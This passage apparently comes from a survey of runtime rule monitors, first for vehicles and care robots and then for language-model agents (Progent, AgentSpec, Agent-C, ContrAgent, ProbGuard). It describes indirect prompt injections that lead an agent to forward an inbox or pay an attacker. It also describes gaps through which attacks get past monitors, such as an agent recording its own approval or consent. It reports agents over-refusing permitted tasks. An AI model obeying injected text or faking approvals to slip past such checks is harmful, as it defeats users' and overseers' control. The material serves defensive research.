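They also installed the monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle and staged three violations on a test road. The monitor detected all three and took about 1.3 milliseconds per computation. In one test, the vehicle approached a slower one, and the monitor reported a violation when the gap fell to 50 metres. In another, the vehicle began driving on the lane line at 30 seconds, and the monitor reported the violation at 36 seconds, as the six-second limit requires.

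Driving has since become a test case for more general tools, including AgentSpec and ProbGuard, two recent monitors for agents that use language models.

### Using an observer to check the assumptions of a proof

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, use an observer to follow the vehicle's surroundings, whereas the traffic monitor follows the vehicle itself. They start from model checking, which needs a model of everything the agent might perceive. Their example is a cruise-control agent with four yes-or-no perceptions: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating.

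The most cautious model allows all 16 combinations at every step, which makes the search slow. Ferrando and colleagues therefore assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which left 10 combinations. They then checked that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually either believe so again or be braking.

| Model of the surroundings | States searched | Time |
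|---|---|---|
| All combinations, written by hand | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| All combinations, generated | 4,906 | 30 min 37 s |
| With the two assumptions, generated | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The proof now holds only for drivers who behave as assumed, so the same description of the surroundings is also used to generate a monitor that runs with the car. Ferrando and colleagues write this description as a trace expression, a formula that describes a set of permitted traces. The simplest kind is an event followed by another trace expression. Operators can put expressions in sequence, allow a choice between them, require a trace to satisfy both, or interleave their events. A filter applies an expression only to the events it concerns and lets all others pass.

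The monitor updates the expression after each event, as in formula progression, and reports an error if the expression does not permit the event. For the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, the process amounts to this small machine:

| State | Driver starts accelerating | Driver stops accelerating | Road becomes safe | Road becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, not accelerating | error | no change | go to "safe, not accelerating" | no change |
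| Safe, not accelerating | go to "safe, accelerating" | no change | no change | go to "unsafe, not accelerating" |
| Safe, accelerating | no change | go to "safe, not accelerating" | no change | error |

Trace expressions can also describe patterns that LTL cannot, such as any number of openings followed by the same number of closings. The cruise-control example doesn't need such patterns.

To test the monitor, Ferrando and colleagues changed the agent so that it no longer overrode the driver. The property was then false in the cautious model, because a driver who keeps accelerating in danger stops the car from ever braking. The property still held under the two assumptions, so the model checker accepted the program. But in a simulator, a driver could cause a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor reported an error as soon as the driver did so.

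Such a report means that the proof no longer covers the situation. The agent may not have broken a law or put anyone in danger. During testing, developers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. On the road, the system can hand control to a person or to a failsafe. The last row of the table shows how easily an assumption can be too strict. If a hazard appears while the driver is accelerating, the monitor reports an error before any human could react, so a useful version would allow for reaction time.

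Ferrando and colleagues admit that trace expressions are hard to read. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021), Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues add EAASL, a simpler language for stating assumptions, and a program that translates it into trace expressions. They apply the method to the cruise control again and to a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity. A Mars rover suits the method because nobody can test the proof's assumptions on Mars beforehand.

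### Rules with "unless" clauses

Robots that work among people also need rules about privacy, courtesy and care. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for writing such rules with ethicists, lawyers and other specialists, and called them SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Each rule has a default and may have exceptions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, give one for a firefighting drone:

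- When the camera starts, sound the alarm,
- unless a person is nearby, in which case fly home,
- unless the temperature is above 35 °C.

The last line has no instruction, so the rule requires nothing when the drone is near a fire and a person is present. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gave such sentences a precise logical form that standard reasoning programs can process. In the version that De Sanctis and colleagues use, each "unless" clause modifies the one before it, so the temperature matters only if a person is nearby. If nobody is there, the drone sounds the alarm at any temperature.

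This reading can have surprising results in longer rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that guides diabetic patients through exercises at a rehabilitation centre. One rule applies when a patient stops exercising during a session. By default, the robot waits a minute and then shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order: the patient did too few repetitions, the patient has already received encouragement, and the patient has physical problems from the exercise.

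| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problems | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | shows the next exercise after a minute |
| yes | no | no | encourages the patient |
| yes | yes | no | asks the patient on its screen how to go on |
| yes | yes | yes | suspends the session and alerts a nurse |
| yes | no | yes | encourages the patient |
| no | no | yes | shows the next exercise after a minute |

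In the last two rows, a patient in pain gets encouragement or another exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot can distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem before it interrupts the session. They say that the robot's ordinary program, not this rule, should handle severe problems. I think this leaves too much outside the rules, and someone who reads only the English sentence could easily believe that a nurse always comes when a patient is in pain.

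### Enforcing the rules around a robot

The system that De Sanctis and colleagues built, SLEEC@run.time, works in a loop around the robot:

1. A monitor turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, a room counts as too warm from 26 °C.
2. An enforcer evaluates the rules and works out what the robot must now do.
3. An executor translates this into tasks, which take precedence over whatever the robot had planned.

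The rules are in a separate file that the enforcer runs directly, so the centre can change them without modifying the robot's program. Before use, the designers check the file for conflicts, such as one rule that would open a door while another would close it.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested nine rules, containing 23 clauses in total, in 750 cases with random conditions. The system chose the expected action every time. On average, the instruction reached the robot 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and evaluating the rules took only 1.7 milliseconds of that time. The longest delay was 104 milliseconds. In artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed below 300 milliseconds for sets of about 300 clauses.

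The perfect score shows that the system evaluates its rules correctly. The test program supplied the conditions in place of the robot's sensors, so the score doesn't show whether the robot would recognise a tired patient. It also doesn't show whether the rules are good, because the expected answers came from the same definition of the rules. To assess the rules themselves, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, but no patients or nurses, and revised the rules after each interview.

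They also showed the exercise rule working on a real humanoid robot. Another of the nine rules tells the robot to wake a sleeping patient gently at mealtime and to alert a nurse if this fails within five minutes. The robot prototype does not yet implement time limits, so the nurse would get no alert.

### When the sensors are wrong

The robustness value helps show when a measurement error could change the verdict. In the safe-distance example, the rear car was 1.6 metres too close at 2 seconds. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 metres, that verdict is uncertain, but the verdict at the start, with a margin of 11.8 metres, would not change. Errors in speed have a larger effect. If the car had measured its own speed as 19.5 m/s instead of 20, the required gap would have fallen from 95.6 to 90.6 metres, and the result would have been a margin of 3.4 metres instead of a violation.

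Failing to detect an object is worse than measuring its distance inexactly. If the vehicle does not detect the car ahead, the distance rule is never triggered, and the monitor reports no violation however small the gap is.

A monitor that shares the vehicle's sensors can't correct such errors. The legal-driving monitor gets its information about other cars from the self-driving system it is checking. Ferrando and colleagues' monitor reads the same reports as the cruise-control agent, so if the software wrongly reports that it is safe to accelerate, both rely on the false report. The Toulouse group wanted the observer and the worker to fail independently. On the road, that would require separate sensors, such as a second camera or roadside equipment.

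None of these experiments measured how perception errors affected the verdicts. The traffic recordings came from cameras above the road, which have a much better view than a car in traffic. SLEEC@run.time received simulated conditions, and Ferrando and colleagues left noise and uncertainty for later work.

### Little time to react

The monitors are fast enough for the machines they check. A car at 20 m/s travels less than 3 centimetres in the 1.3 milliseconds that the legal-driving monitor takes. It would travel 1.5 metres in the 76 milliseconds that SLEEC@run.time takes, but the robot SLEEC@run.time checks moves among patients, at much lower speeds.

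A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 26 metres to stop, even when braking hard at 7.6 m/s². To prevent a crash, an observer therefore has to act while the robustness is still positive, or predict where the cars will be. Yu and colleagues deliberately left out prediction because they wanted verdicts based only on what the vehicle had done. They note that the same system could advise the vehicle if it also received predictions and planned decisions.

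Blocking an action also works less well for robots and vehicles than for a database, where a record stays in place if an observer refuses its deletion. If an observer refuses a car's lane change, the car keeps moving, perhaps towards the obstacle the lane change was meant to avoid, so the enforcer must supply a safe alternative. De Sanctis and colleagues add that a robot can change tasks safely only from a stable state, so an enforced task may have to wait until the robot reaches one.

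### Laws that must be broken in an emergency

Felicíssimo's driver agent, whose wife was in labour, had a good reason to run a red light. A self-driving vehicle may have to cross a lane line to avoid a child, and a monitor that enforces the law must decide at once whether to allow it. One solution is to rank the rules, so that the vehicle may cross the line because avoiding a collision matters more. Yu and colleagues cite the "rulebooks" of Censi and colleagues, which arrange rules in a hierarchy, and a planner by Xiao and colleagues that gives traffic laws different priorities.

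"Unless" clauses solve the problem one case at a time. Under the care robot's rules, when a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they must wait, unless their glucose is low. In that case, it brings a suitable snack and informs a nurse. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) discusses a home robot that may call for help after a fall. Requiring the person's assent respects their wishes, but someone who is unconscious cannot give it, so the designers revised the rule. The revision helps only if the robot can distinguish a person who does not respond from one who has refused.

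## Rule monitors for language-model agents (2024–2026)

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that acts on its output. They give the model a list of tools, such as an e-mail search or a refund function, and the model calls a tool by writing its name and arguments in a fixed format. The surrounding software, called the agent framework, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

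### Why the observer follows tool calls

An observer can learn little from the model's computation, because nobody can reliably translate its vast number of arithmetic operations into plans. The model's written reasoning is free text, and small changes in the wording of a task can change the model's decisions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore places the check at the tool call. All of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through such calls, and each call has a name and typed arguments that a program can compare with a rule. A call is only a request until the framework runs the tool, so an observer that receives it first can refuse it. The Toulouse observers, by contrast, received a message when it was already on the bus. Minsky's controllers, like Progent's check, sat between the agent and whatever it could affect.

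Attacks on these agents also take effect through tool calls. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an e-mail that asks the reader to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The model receives the user's task and the e-mail as parts of one text, and it may follow the instructions in both.

### One call from proposal to execution

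Suppose the company's records agent runs on a language model and has a tool called delete_record. With a monitor installed, a call to this tool takes the following course:

1. The model writes a call to delete_record with the argument 23. The database has not changed yet.
2. The framework passes the call to the monitor instead of the tool.
3. The monitor maps the call to the event delete(23).
4. It checks the law against this event and the trace so far, looking for an earlier approve(23).
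5. If it finds the approval, the framework runs the tool. If not, the monitor refuses the call or asks a person to decide.
6. The model receives the tool's result or a message explaining the refusal, and continues from there.

After a refusal, the monitor must leave delete(23) out of the trace, as SCAAR did with blocked messages.

Event mapping is easy here because the tool does only one thing. Many agents also have a general tool that runs any program or database command. An agent could use it to delete a hundred records in one call, and the monitor would have to determine from the command's text which records it affects. If a program assembles the command while running, even the text may not be enough.

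### AgentSpec: a trigger, conditions and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing such checks. Their first example is a rule for an agent that can transfer money:

- trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer;
- check: the recipient is not a family member;
- enforce: ask the user to inspect the transfer.

If a user asks the agent to send 100 dollars to their son Bob, who regularly receives money, the transfer goes through, but if the agent picks a different Bob, it has to wait for the user's permission. Other rules can stop the agent, run a predefined action such as slowing a car, or make the model re-examine its plan. Each condition in a rule is a Python function that receives the user's request and the run so far. A programmer can therefore write a condition about earlier events, but the rule language has no operators such as "before"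 or "until".

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs Python programs. They gave it 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark, 30 in each of 25 risk categories, and the agent tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 percent. The rules flagged nothing in two categories because the agent had not written the flaw it was told to write. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91 percent, which fits the "over 90%" that Wang and colleagues report. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one interruption in six was unnecessary.

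This agent's only tool is the Python interpreter, so the conditions have to examine source code. One rule checks for programs that fetch a page from an address outside an approved list and then pass on its contents. Wang and colleagues consider this a sufficient first safeguard, and note that tracing how data moves through the program would make the rule more accurate.

The second agent controls a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, including 79 percent of those that would break something. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. One rule lets the robot pour water only on objects listed as safe to get wet. This protects a laptop, but it also stops the robot from pouring water on an unlisted object that water wouldn't damage.

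The third was Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. It obeyed the law, as written in the rules, in every run of eight test scenarios. Both the rules and the scenarios came from one earlier project, FixDrive. Similarly, the rules for the Python agent were based on the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The three tests therefore show that AgentSpec can express many different rules, but they provide less evidence about risks that the rule writers did not know in advance. AgentSpec's checks took milliseconds.

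### Progent: permissions that change during the task

AgentSpec lets an action through unless a rule intervenes, whereas Progent, by Shi and colleagues, blocks every tool call that no rule allows. Each Progent rule allows or forbids calls to a tool depending on the call's arguments, and forbidding rules take priority over allowing ones. Because an agent needs different permissions for different tasks, a language model writes the rules at the start of each task and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

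In one example, a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an e-mail from Alice. Alice wants it to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker.

| Agent's call | Decision | Proposed change of permissions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
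| find Alice's e-mail | allowed | add reading e-mails, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack: needs approval |
| look up the user's Slack name | allowed | limit Slack messages to that name: automatic |
| read 20 recent e-mails | allowed | add sending e-mail, if the injection fools the model: needs approval, refused |
| send the inbox to the attacker | blocked | none |
| post the summary to the user's Slack | allowed | none |

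The useful request for more permissions and the harmful one both come from the text of an e-mail, so Progent does not rely on the language model to tell them apart. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions on numbers and text can all hold at once. With A(P) for the set of calls that permissions P allow, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

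A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change that the language model proposes can take effect without approval only if it shrinks the set of allowed calls. Any other change needs approval from a person or from a policy set in advance.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work, where attacks are instructions injected into tool results. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, ASB. The researchers report that the agent did its ordinary tasks about as well as before.

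In these tests the approver accepted every expansion of the agent's permissions, to simulate a careless user. The guarantee therefore contributed nothing, and the attack rates were low because GPT-4o wrote sensible permissions. The initial permissions alone, which it wrote before seeing any untrusted text, reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. Only 6 percent of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a careful user would have little to review but would have to recognise the harmful requests.

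*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete permissions, and because injected text in a tool result may cause an update to loosen them. The solver detects such loosening, but a user who approves it removes the protection. Progent also can't prevent harm from actions that the permissions allow. In the example, it allows a Slack message with any text, so an injected instruction could still put a false statement in the summary.

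### Agent-C: rules about order

Progent compares each call with the permissions in force at that moment, so a law about the order of events has to be written as a series of changes to those permissions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which lets developers write such laws directly. Under one such law, before a shop's customer-service agent looks up an order, it must have successfully called the tool that identifies a customer by e-mail address. The order must also belong to that customer. Agent-C can look up the order's owner in the shop's database, so the law isn't limited to what appears in the trace.

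Agent-C translates each law into first-order logic, which can make statements about all steps or some step of a run. If approvals and deletions were both tool calls, the company's deletion law would become:

for every step t and record x: if the call at t is delete(x), there is a step t′ < t at which the call is approve(x)

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses an SMT solver to check whether any completed run starting with this trace could obey the rule. If none could, the call would get the verdict "violated" in three-valued LTL, except that Agent-C considers only finite runs.

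How Agent-C responds to a forbidden call depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, which developers can run themselves, Agent-C can control the choice of each token. It deletes the rejected call back to the start of the tool's name and lets the model write another, without processing the whole input again. With a commercial model that runs on the provider's computers, it has to resend the whole input. After a set number of failures, it substitutes a harmless call that records an error. The model can still write a forbidden call, but Agent-C never runs it. Kamath and colleagues prove that a trace that obeys the law still obeys it after any call Agent-C allows.

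Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, where a language model plays the customers of a shop or an airline, and on 17 added tasks with malicious customers for each business. The company's policy was written in the languages of Agent-C and AgentSpec, and given as text to DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether agents follow a policy. The table shows the results for the shop, with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as the agent.

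| Guard | Ordinary runs that obeyed the policy | Ordinary tasks completed lawfully | Malicious goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

Without a guard, stronger models also broke the policy. In the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed it in 93 percent of ordinary runs and helped malicious customers achieve their goal in 29 percent of the added tasks. Agent-C raised the first figure to 100 percent and cut the second to 0, while the share of ordinary tasks completed lawfully rose from 76.5 to 80.5 percent. Agent-C did not always outperform AgentSpec. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, the agent completed 35.8 percent lawfully under Agent-C and 38.7 percent under AgentSpec. An ordinary task with this model took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, 409 under AgentSpec,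 494 under DynaGuard and 333 without a guard.

The score of 100 percent means that the agents obeyed the rules as Kamath and colleagues wrote them, on the tasks tested. This result follows almost directly from the design, because a call that breaks a written rule can't run. An agent that never called a tool would also score 100 percent, so the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule is more informative.

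The formal rules can also differ from the policy. The shop's policy says that a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formal condition requires either the original payment method or one with "gift_card" in its name. It doesn't require the card to exist or to belong to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, a refund to somebody else's gift card would count as compliant.

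Some events in the policy are not tool calls. For example, the agent must get the customer's explicit consent before certain changes, but the customer gives it in conversation. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which records the consent in the trace. If the model calls this tool without having asked the customer, the monitor receives a record of consent that nobody gave. Similarly, Modgil and colleagues' finance department could report a payment it had not made, because its own message counted as payment.

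### ContrAgent: contracts and the end of a session

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a version of LTL for finite runs. In their system, ContrAgent, each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. Ferrando and colleagues' cruise-control monitor also reported failed assumptions, but it did not check whether the agent fulfilled its own duties.

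ContrAgent turns each formula into a monitor much as Bauer and colleagues do, but tracks counts and amounts separately. Suppose a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to 42 dollars. If the agent gets approval and then proposes a refund of 50 dollars, ContrAgent blocks the call before the tool runs because the amount exceeds the limit. A contract can also specify a safer call to use instead, or have ContrAgent ask a person. The model receives a message that names the contract and, where possible, the step the model should take first.

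A monitor can use the end of a session to check obligations that have no deadline. If every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation, the verdict on a missing confirmation stays "undecided" while the agent works. When the agent is about to finish, ContrAgent reminds it to send the confirmation. ContrAgent can't force the agent to do so, but it records a violation if the agent doesn't.

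Xiao and colleagues tested enforcement on SOPBench, which gives agents written procedures for banks, hotels, libraries and four other kinds of service. The procedures allow some tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks for each service. Without a guard, a task took about 2 seconds.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
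|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure and no guard | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Instructions and judges led to many unnecessary refusals, especially when procedures were complicated. For tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent completed 18 percent of permitted tasks when it had the procedure in its instructions, 6 percent with the judge, and 100 percent with ContrAgent. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked through instructions alone fell from 94 to 45 percent. With ContrAgent it stayed at 98 percent, although the weaker agent completed only 68 percent of permitted tasks.

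These procedures suit a rule monitor well because SOPBench supplies them as structured conditions, so Xiao and colleagues did not have to interpret a long policy document. Still, their contracts caught only about 75 percent of the violations in a large set of recorded SOPBench runs, mainly because the contracts did not cover every condition. Two of the three authors also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so independent tests would be valuable.

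### ProbGuard: warning before a violation

The monitors described so far act when the next call would break a law, which is late for some laws. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If it goes to the front door to fetch a parcel with the stove on, it hasn't yet broken the law, but it has become more likely to. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) estimates this likelihood from earlier runs.

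ProbGuard first reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of these facts is an abstract state. ProbGuard then counts how often one state follows another to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In an example from Wang, Wei and colleagues, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" ended with the stove on, a probability of about 17 percent.

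The following invented chain shows how ProbGuard turns such counts into a warning.

| Current state | Next state | Recorded cases | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: stove on, robot in the kitchen | Finished: stove off | 70 of 100 | 0.7 |
| Cooking | Away: stove on, robot elsewhere | 30 of 100 | 0.3 |
| Away | Cooking | 24 of 30 | 0.8 |
| Away | Violation: away for over ten minutes | 6 of 30 | 0.2 |

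Let c be the probability that a robot that is now cooking will never reach the violation, and a the same probability for a robot that is away. "Finished" is safe for good, so:

c = 0.7 + 0.3a

a = 0.8c

Substituting the second equation into the first gives c = 0.7 + 0.24c, so c = 0.7 / 0.76 ≈ 0.92 and a ≈ 0.74. If the operator wants a warning whenever the probability of staying safe falls below 0.9, the robot can cook without triggering one, but triggers one as soon as it leaves the kitchen. With a limit of 0.95, it would trigger one as soon as it turned on the stove.

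A robot that triggers this kind of warning may still obey the law. According to the chain, 74 of every 100 robots that leave the kitchen would do so without any warning. The chain also treats a robot that left nine minutes ago like one that has just left, because both are in the state "Away". To check traffic laws with deadlines, Wang, Wei and colleagues combine the chain with a countdown, so the time remaining becomes part of the state.

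The probability of rare events is also difficult to estimate from counts. If all 30 absences in the example had ended with the robot's return, the estimated probability of a violation would be zero. ProbGuard can avoid this by adding one to the count of every physically possible step, which gives 1/32, or about 3 percent.

When the probability of staying safe is too low, ProbGuard can add an alert to the model's instructions or halt the agent. In household tests, alerts reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent completed 80 percent as many tasks as it did without a monitor. The strictest halting setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with alerts. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

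Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo in seven scenarios that each end in a violation. It warned before every violation, but not always early enough to be useful. When it was set to warn if the probability of staying safe fell below 0.3, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds ahead. When the threshold was 0.7, they came 0.8 to 38.7 seconds ahead. The earliest warning at a setting with no false alarms came 15.8 seconds ahead. In most scenarios, these warnings came earlier than those of REDriver, a monitor that uses the robustness values of signal temporal logic.

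Wang, Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability is very likely to be close to the true one. They used 30 runs for each driving scenario, far fewer than this guarantee requires. The chain also describes the agent as it behaved during those runs, so a developer who replaced the underlying model would need to record new runs.

### Language models as judges

A guard can also be a second language model that reads the policy in English and judges what the agent does. DynaGuard works this way, as did the judge in the SOPBench test. GuardAgent and ShieldAgent combine the two approaches. According to Wang and colleagues, GuardAgent automatically generates guardrails to enforce safety policies, but each agent needs some manual work. ShieldAgent turns policy documents into rules, then uses probabilities to estimate how relevant each rule is to the situation.

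A language model acting as judge cannot guarantee that a forbidden call will be stopped. In one τ-bench conversation, a customer asked to return a camera, and the agent looked up and disclosed her order without first identifying her. The judge model DynaGuard allowed this, although the policy text forbids it. A judge may also give different verdicts on the same trace, and an attacker's text may influence it. A rule monitor gives the same verdict each time, and an operator can find the rule and the event that led to it.

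However, a judge can apply rules about meaning. A rule monitor can check that the agent sent a refund notice, but it can't easily check whether the notice is misleading or rude. The university in Alechina and colleagues' example had the same problem checking whether feedback was proper. In AgentDojo, 82 percent of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some only made the agent give the user a wrong answer.

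Xiao and colleagues also used ContrAgent to identify unsafe behaviour in recorded conversations from the R-Judge benchmark. It found 87 percent of the unsafe conversations, and 97 percent of its reports were correct. It did better than GPT-4o as a judge, but worse than AgentAuditor, a judge that can also consult a memory of earlier cases. The conversations ContrAgent missed were unsafe because of what they meant rather than which tools the agent called. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such harms need a separate check of the content.

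### Rules written by language models

Language models can also write the rules that a monitor then applies mechanically, as Progent does for every task. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model a description of each agent, its tools and a few sample rules, and asked for new AgentSpec rules. For the Python agent, they also supplied 75 risky cases as examples and tested the rules on the rest. The rules stopped 87 percent of the risky programs. For driving, where o1 received no example cases, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

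The result for the household robot is unclear. The abstract of *AgentSpec* gives a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent, which would mean that the rules missed more than a quarter of the dangerous cases. But a table in the paper gives 95.56 percent as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is the recall. The lower recall figure is safer to rely on.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into Agent-C rules. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these rules produced the same results as the hand-written ones. In both cases, 100 percent of runs obeyed the policy and the agent completed 42 percent of tasks. The generated rules differed from the hand-written ones and tended to include checks that other rules already covered. The two sets may still produce different results on requests that no test customer made.

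In ContrAgent, the language model writes the temporal structure of a rule with blanks, and a fixed program fills the blanks from a list of conditions the monitor can check. This prevents references to events that the monitor can't observe. A formula can still have the wrong meaning, so the system translates each one back into English for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues used only libraries that people had inspected, and left the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

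## Rule monitors tested on recorded runs and in deployment (2025–2026)

The developers of AgentSpec, Agent-C and ContrAgent mostly wrote rules for a particular agent or business and tested them on tasks of that kind. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well a few general rules work on attacks that other researchers had recorded. They converted the records into traces and replayed them through MonPoly, the monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. They didn't run an agent, so their results show which runs a monitor would have flagged but not how an agent would have responded to a refusal.

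### Five general rules

Each rule requires an approval before one class of risky action:

- destroying something, such as deleting a file;
- removing a protection, such as disabling a safeguard;
- committing money, such as making a transfer;
- sending data out, such as e-mailing or uploading it;
- operating a device or changing a setting.

The first is a general form of the company's deletion law:

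always, for all a ( destructive(a) → once approved(a) )

A program classifies each tool call by keywords in the tool's name, such as "delete" or "transfer". It recognises approvals the same way, from words such as "confirm". In this simple version, one approval covers every later action in the run.

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. The AgentDojo runs were mainly those of GPT-4o without any defence. STAC contains only attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually. R-Judge contains safe and unsafe agent records from many domains.

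| Collection | Runs | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,931 successful attacks, 123 harmless runs | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| STAC | 483 attacks | 71.8% | none to test |
| R-Judge | 301 unsafe, 270 safe | 23.6% | 16.3% |

In the 22 sets of AgentDojo runs without a defence, the rules flagged 48.4 to 91.7 percent of successful attacks and 16.7 to 34.8 percent of harmless runs, depending on the model.

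The result on R-Judge is weak because most of the benchmark's unsafe records do harm through the meaning of a text, for example by revealing private information or giving dangerous advice, and this harm is not visible in the sequence of tool calls. ContrAgent's much better result on R-Judge suggests that more specific rules can help.

On STAC, MonPoly flagged the same 347 chains as the formally verified VeriMon, DejaVu and the researchers' own program, so a mistake in evaluating the formula is unlikely. But all four use the same mapping from tool calls to events, so they would share any mistake in it. In one chain, the agent calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes something. The mapping treats the first call as an approval, even though the agent made the call itself, so none of the four flags the chain. This is a miss because every STAC chain is an attack.

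### When the alarm comes

In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7 percent, the first alarm came at that call, which is still early enough to block it if the monitor checks calls before they run. The remaining 29.9 percent raised no alarm. For STAC attacks, an alarm came before the final step in only 11.8 percent of chains.

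Some of the early alarms may have been unrelated to the attack. An agent under attack often also works on the user's ordinary task, and ordinary tasks triggered alarms in 29.3 percent of the harmless runs.

### How many alarms would be real

In the GPT-4o runs, 98 percent of the recorded tasks contain an attempted attack. An agent at work would presumably meet attacks far less often. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a successful attack and the rules perform as they did on AgentDojo. In 100,000 runs, the monitor would then flag:

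| Kind of run | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 100 | 70 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 29,271 |

The share of alarms that are real is:

(0.001 × 0.701) / (0.001 × 0.701 + 0.999 × 0.293) ≈ 0.0024

That means 0.24 percent of the alarms, or about one in 420, would be real. If a person needed one minute to check each alarm, finding one attack would take about seven hours. The share of real alarms depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one run in ten contained a successful attack, 21 percent of the alarms would be real.

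If one run in 1,000 is an attack, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07 percent, or one harmless run in 1,400, for half the alarms to be real. A sample of 123 harmless runs is far too small to confirm such a rate. Even if the monitor had flagged none of them, the true rate could have been as high as about 3 percent. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the five rules can help select runs for human review but should not block actions automatically.

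### A rule about this payee

The false alarms arise because ordinary tasks also involve risky actions. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 19 of 24 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs with the same three calls.

| Call | Ordinary run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | finds a supplier's invoice | finds an injected instruction to pay an attacker |
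| get_transactions | returns earlier payments, including some to the supplier | returns the same earlier payments |
| send_money | pays the supplier's known account | pays an account that appears only in the e-mail |

A rule that requires approval for every transfer flags both runs, because neither contains an approval. A rule about the payee separates them:

always, for all p ( transfer(p) → once known_payee(p) )

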